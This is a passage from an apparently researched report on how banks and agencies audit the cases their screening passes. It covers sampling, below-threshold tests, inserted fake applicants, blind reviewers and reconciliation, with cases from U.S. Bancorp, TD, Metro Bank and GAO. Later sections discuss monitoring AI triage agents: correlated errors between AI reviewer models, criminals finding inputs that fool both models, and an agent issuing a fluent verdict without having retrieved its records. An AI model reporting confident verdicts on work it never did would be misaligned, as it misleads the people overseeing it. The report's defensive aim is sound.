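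In these cases the sample included offenders, but the auditors lacked the information, time or specialist knowledge to recognise them. They also usually did not examine the books of a taxpayer's private businesses. A small separate programme of random audits of one common type of business found about 20 percent of net income unreported, five times what the individual audits had detected. Guyton and colleagues stress that the weakness lay in the audit procedures of the time and not necessarily in random selection. A bank that checks each sampled payment only briefly may likewise find nothing wrong, but that result would be weak evidence that the payments are legitimate.

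In their theoretical model, if concealment has a fixed cost, people with a lot to hide will pay it, and a higher chance of an audit makes concealment more worthwhile. More random review could therefore push the most serious offenders towards methods that a review would not detect.

### Sampling by value or recent change

A bank can pick cases to check at random but give some a higher chance of being picked. The IRS took 12,003 of the audited taxpayers from the top 1 percent of reported incomes, making that group's share of the audits about 11 times its share of the population. Researchers then weighted the results to represent the whole population.

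Suppose 10,000 of the million passed payments are unusually large. The table gives the chance that a sample of 3,000 includes at least one of the ten criminal payments.

| How the bank draws the sample | All ten are large | All ten are ordinary |
|---|---|---|
| 3,000 from all payments alike | 3% | 3% |
| 1,500 large and 1,500 ordinary | 80% | 1.5% |

Sampling by value protects well against the biggest losses and forces criminals to use smaller payments, which takes longer and needs more accounts. But criminals often split their money anyway. The bank also learns less about ordinary payments, because a clean sample of 1,500 gives an upper bound of 0.2 percent instead of 0.1 percent.

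Sampling by recent change makes a case more likely to be checked if the account has a new owner, new contact details or a new pattern of payments. This is suited to detecting the schemes described earlier in which criminals took over a company or account with a good record. It also makes sense to sample more heavily after a change in triage itself, such as a higher threshold or a new version of an agent, because new errors are most likely to appear then.

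### Below-the-line testing

Below-the-line testing examines cases just under an alert threshold. If many of them are suspicious, the threshold is too high. The test is especially useful for catching criminals who know roughly where the threshold is and stay slightly below it.

The best evidence comes from a statement of facts that U.S. Bancorp, the parent of what was then the fifth-largest US bank, agreed with the Department of Justice in 2018. The bank's monitoring software scored transactions by how unusual they were, and the bank set it to raise a fixed number of alerts each month. The bank cut this number from 1,500 in 2004 to 500 by 2009, even though it was growing. It also capped the alerts from the scenarios that triggered the most. In June 2013, one report on wire transfers flagged over 57,000 customers, some possibly duplicates, and investigators reviewed fewer than 100.

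Staff tested a few items below the thresholds each month. By October 2009 they had examined 47 and filed suspicious activity reports on 17, or 36 percent (misstated as 26 percent in an internal memo). By November 2011, 30 to 80 percent of the items they tested in four scenarios led to a report, compared with only about 4 percent of ordinary alerts in the industry survey described earlier. On those figures, reviewing extra alerts would have given the bank far more reports per alert than a typical bank got from its normal queue.

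The staff wanted to lower the thresholds, but the bank had too few investigators to handle the extra alerts. In April 2012 it stopped the tests instead. The excuse recorded in the minutes was that most of the customers concerned would eventually cross the threshold anyway. The employee who came up with this excuse admitted basing it on a small sample, in which fewer than half had done so.

The bank later reanalysed six months of transactions without the caps and with wider coverage. This produced 24,179 more alerts and 2,121 suspicious activity reports, covering $719 million. About 9 percent of the extra alerts led to a report, a much smaller share than in the tests. Suspicious cases probably become rarer further below the threshold, although the reanalysis also covered other gaps. The narrow band a bank tests may therefore not represent everything it passes.

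A bank can know about below-threshold testing and still fail to do it. According to the Department of Justice, a senior TD executive told colleagues after U.S. Bancorp settled its case in February 2018 that TD tested below every threshold. TD had largely stopped this testing by then.

An AI agent can close an alert without giving a score, so there may be no threshold to test below. The bank could ask the agent to rate its confidence, but would first have to check that the agent makes more errors when its confidence is low. The bank could also run the agent several times on the same alert, rewording the facts each time, and have people review the alerts where the verdict changes. This seems a reasonable substitute, but it would miss errors the agent makes in every run.

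### Inserted test cases

Reviewing a random sample of passed cases estimates what share of them are bad. The number missing from the detection formula is the share of bad cases that triage passes. An institution can estimate this by inserting test cases it has made up, since it knows the right answer for each one.

Airports insert fake threats mainly to test screeners, but the same method can test a whole screening pipeline. GAO's *Patient Protection and Affordable Care Act* (2025) describes a test in which investigators applied for subsidised health insurance for 20 invented people through the US government's online marketplace. The marketplace's software checks each applicant's identity and income against official records and requests documents if something does not match.

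The marketplace approved all four applications that GAO submitted for 2024, although they used Social Security numbers that the government had never issued. The automated check correctly flagged some of the four, and the marketplace asked for proof. GAO sent none, but the coverage and subsidy payments went ahead. For 2025, 18 of GAO's 20 fictitious applicants still had coverage in September, at a cost of more than $10,000 a month in subsidies.

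GAO warns that these results do not generalise to all applicants. They prove that the weakness exists but do not show how many people exploit it. A bank using fake customers would also need legal approval, and its staff would have to remove them from the records afterwards to keep them out of training data and reports to the authorities.

Test cases are much easier to run on an AI agent, because the bank can put thousands of invented alerts through a copy of it overnight. The bank can also take a real alert, change one fact, such as a date of birth or the wording of an invoice, and see whether the verdict changes when it should. But running more variations of known schemes doesn't test whether the agent would catch a new one.

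### A second reviewer who cannot see the verdict

A second person can review a sample of closed cases without seeing the score, the first verdict or the notes. This reduces automation bias. If someone outside the team assigns the cases at random, as in Madagascar's customs reform, a criminal cannot easily arrange for a friendly reviewer.

Having two analysts separately examine the same passed cases also helps to estimate how much reviewers miss. If the second analyst finds 30 crimes and the first found 24 of them, the first analyst's detection rate is about 80 percent. This rate can then be used in the sampling arithmetic. But if both analysts overlook the same kind of crime, the estimate will be too high, and the error won't be visible in their results.

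The main drawback is that reviewing the sample takes twice as long, which may tempt a bank to fake the independence. The U.S. Bancorp employee who managed the monitoring software wrote its validation report himself and asked a colleague to sign as reviewer. He assured the colleague that he was "not making any representation that you are validating anything".

### A second AI model as the reviewer

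Perhaps people need not do this work at all, since a second AI model could cheaply recheck every alert that the first one closed. How much this helps depends on whether the two models make the same mistakes. Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, give the formula:

both miss = *p*₁*p*₂ + *ρ* × √(*p*₁(1 − *p*₁) × *p*₂(1 − *p*₂))

Here *p*₁ and *p*₂ are the two models' error rates, and *ρ* is the correlation between their errors, which is zero if the errors are unrelated. Suppose the bank has 1,000 alerts that it should report. The first model wrongly closes 10 percent of them, and the second would wrongly close 5 percent.

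| Second model | Reportable alerts that nobody sees |
|---|---|
| None | 100 |
| Unrelated errors | 5 |
| Correlation of 0.26 | 22 |
| Correlation of 0.36 | 29 |
| All its errors shared with the first model | 50 |

The two middle correlations are averages that Gorbett and colleagues measured, one for pairs of models from different families and one for pairs from the same family. They tested 15 models on whether statements were true, using readings of the models' internal activity, so the values for a bank's alerts could be quite different. At these correlations, the second model still removes more than 70 percent of the misses, but it leaves four to six times as many misses as it would if the two models' errors were unrelated.

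In the same tests, choosing a second model from another developer lowered the correlation but barely changed the share of false statements that both models accepted. That share fell from 9.8 to 8.9 percent with one way of reading the models and rose from 8.4 to 8.9 percent with another. Differences in accuracy between models mattered more, so a bank choosing a second model should probably give accuracy priority over having a different developer.

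Accurate models can make the same mistakes as each other. Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) found in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* that when two models both answered a multiple-choice question wrongly, they chose the same wrong answer 60 percent of the time on one benchmark, against 33 percent expected from random guessing. More accurate models agreed on wrong answers more often.

Adding more models does not solve this. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, had nine models from seven families judge whether one sentence followed from another. Their votes carried about as much information as two independent ones:

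effective votes = 9 ÷ (1 + 8 × 0.39) ≈ 2.2

The models' errors had an average correlation of 0.39. All nine models were wrong on 51 of 1,000 items, compared with fewer than one expected if their errors were independent. When all nine agreed, they were right only 91 percent of the time. Some of these errors may be reasonable disagreements, because the answer counted as right was the one most of 100 people had chosen.

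The evidence on panels of AI models is mixed. In *SynthAVE* (2026), a study of product labelling, 21 AI judges were equivalent to only about 2.6 independent votes, but the panel still did better than any single judge. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), a majority vote of 15 models scored 84 percent, below the best model's 91 percent, yet on 98 percent of the questions at least one of the models was right.

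That last figure suggests that a majority vote is the wrong rule for checking low-risk verdicts. A bank would catch more if it sent an alert to a person whenever any model flagged it. With 15 models, though, someone would probably have to read most of the alerts, and the screening would no longer save time.

All these averages also assume that criminals do not adapt to the models. A criminal who finds a method that gets past both models can use it repeatedly, and the second model adds no protection against it. The risk is greater if both models read the same misleading invoice. Giving the second model different evidence, such as the bank's own payment records without the customer's documents, might therefore help more than using a model from a different developer.

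Gorbett and colleagues also propose a check that needs no known answers. Someone asks both models about a statement and its opposite. If both models accept both statements, they share at least one error. In their worked example, this catches six of ten shared errors. In the other four, both models confidently reject the true statement, which looks like agreement on the right answer, so people still have to review some of the cases that both models passed.

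### Counting every case

If a case never reached the screen and is missing from the list of passed cases, none of these checks will find it. The institution can find it through reconciliation, by comparing all the cases it received with all those it screened.

Metro Bank, a UK bank, began automated transaction monitoring in June 2016. According to the FCA's *Final Notice* (2024), if a customer opened an account and used it on the same day, the account's details did not reach the monitoring system. The system then rejected that customer's transactions until the bank next updated the account record. This fault affected about 166,000 accounts. Together with other data problems, it kept more than 60 million transactions, worth over £51 billion, out of monitoring.

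For almost three years nobody compared the records sent with the records received. Staff found the fault in April 2019 while testing an upgrade to a different system. A fix that July brought in at least 99.7 percent of the transactions, but the bank could not tell how well it had worked. In December 2020 it introduced a daily check that the number of records the monitoring system had accepted or rejected equaled the number sent. Staff received an email if the numbers differed.

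Such a control costs very little relative to what it can find. A similar comparison exposed the 7.2 percent of declarations that bypassed random assignment in Madagascar. The £51 billion in missed transactions at Metro is not a clear measure of the harm. When the bank reviewed those transactions, it filed 153 suspicious activity reports, but it had already filed 1,403 on the customers concerned, so it had evidently noticed many of these customers in other ways.

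Matching totals prove only that the monitoring system received what the bank meant to send. TD never meant to send its domestic ACH payments, so a daily count like Metro's would have matched at TD too. The check has to compare the monitoring system's total with the full ledger of payments.

Checking an AI agent requires a more detailed count, because the agent might receive an alert but fail to open an attachment, or get no reply from a database, and still produce a fluent verdict. The bank should be able to see which records the agent retrieved from the databases' own logs, not from the agent's notes.

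### Reports from staff, victims and the authorities

Employees sometimes notice problems that no test was designed to find. The FCA found that junior staff at Metro had raised concerns about unmonitored data in 2017 and 2018. In January 2018 a steering group agreed to review the matter, but the decision was left out of the final minutes because senior staff wanted to understand the issue better first. The group did not discuss it again until the fault was discovered 15 months later.

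At U.S. Bancorp, people without an account could send money by Western Union from the bank's branches, and the monitoring software did not cover these transfers. Branch staff filled in forms about suspicious ones. The security department investigated the forms that mentioned fraud, but nobody investigated those about money laundering until June 2013, four years after the service began.

A reporting channel therefore needs someone outside the team that runs triage who has the time and authority to act on reports. Neither the software nor a team with a backlog should be able to close a report unread. TD's team in effect did this when it told branches to stop sending referrals. The employee who files a report should also get an answer, so that they don't mistake silence for approval.

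Information from outside matters most for the rare, targeted crimes that random review tends to miss. In the US health insurance marketplace, officials received about 275,000 complaints between January and August 2024 from people whose insurance had been started or changed without their consent. A victim can report such a change even if the screening software doesn't flag it.

Money laundering seldom produces complaints like these, but legal demands can serve a similar purpose. U.S. Bancorp received several subpoenas about Scott Tucker, who ran an illegal lending business and put his companies in the names of Native American tribes. In 2009 the State of California demanded records to examine whether the arrangement was a sham. Tucker's contact at the bank congratulated him when a court blocked the demand. None of the subpoenas led the bank's anti-money-laundering staff to investigate. More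 than $2 billion passed through the business between 2008 and 2012, mostly via accounts at the bank.

An AI agent could help by grouping complaints about the same account or company. But if it can also dismiss them, the reporting channel becomes another stage of triage with the same weakness. Staff may also make fewer useful reports as agents take over routine cases.

### When trusted status should expire

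A good record is evidence about the people and behaviour that produced it. Trusted status should therefore lapse when a business changes hands or the activity on an account changes, and be restored only after a new check. Medicare's 36-month rule for the sale of suppliers is a limited version of this policy.

The evidence for this safeguard is weaker than for the others because it comes from cases where the safeguard was missing, not from tests of its effects. TD had no scenario that looked for changes in a customer's behaviour, although the Department of Justice calls such changes a standard sign of suspicious activity. David's network was able to use accounts with clean histories.

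A fresh check also has to test the customer's story. U.S. Bancorp rated Tucker's accounts high-risk and made periodic site visits. Its employees went to his offices in Kansas even though the forms gave the tribes' addresses, and they accepted company papers that supposedly came from different tribes but were identical except for the name. Nobody asked to speak to the tribal officials who were supposed to control the money.

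Much of the burden falls on honest customers, since a growing business or one that passes from parent to child may lose its fast treatment for a while. Old verdicts also need an expiry rule if an AI agent relies on them. If the agent treats last year's closed alert as evidence that this year's is harmless, one mistake can lead to many more. The bank could store the facts behind each verdict and review the verdict when any of them changes.

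### The cost in staff time

Randomly rechecking passed cases is an inefficient way to catch criminals, and managers may object that the reviewers could be working on alerts instead. *Tradeoffs in Streaming Binary Classification under Limited Inspection Resources* (2021) shows that the share of fraud found by random review rises only in proportion to the number of inspections, so examining 0.3 percent of payments will find roughly 0.3 percent of the fraud.

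Random rechecks are useful mainly because they provide information about the rest of the pipeline. The two hypothetical agents described earlier each closed 9,500 alerts, which included 20 reportable cases for the good agent and 200 for the bad one. If people rechecked a random 5 percent of each agent's closed alerts, or 475, they would expect to find about one reportable case from the good agent and ten from the bad one. The bank would still avoid 95 percent of the reviews that the agent had replaced.

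An insurer can also compromise between learning about fraud and catching it. In a method Revelas and colleagues describe, the insurer chooses claims at random, with each claim's chance of selection proportional to its predicted risk. A claim rated at 10 percent is ten times as likely to be investigated as one rated at 1 percent, but the low-rated claim may still be chosen. Press's square-root rule would shift more of the effort towards low-rated claims.

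The checks themselves are often a small part of the expense. At FinCEN's 20 minutes per case, the 47 items that U.S. Bancorp had tested by October 2009 would have taken about 16 hours. The bank lacked enough staff to deal with the alerts that the tests showed it was missing. It had 32 investigators in 2012, and after regulators intervened it employed 228 people whose work included investigating alerts.
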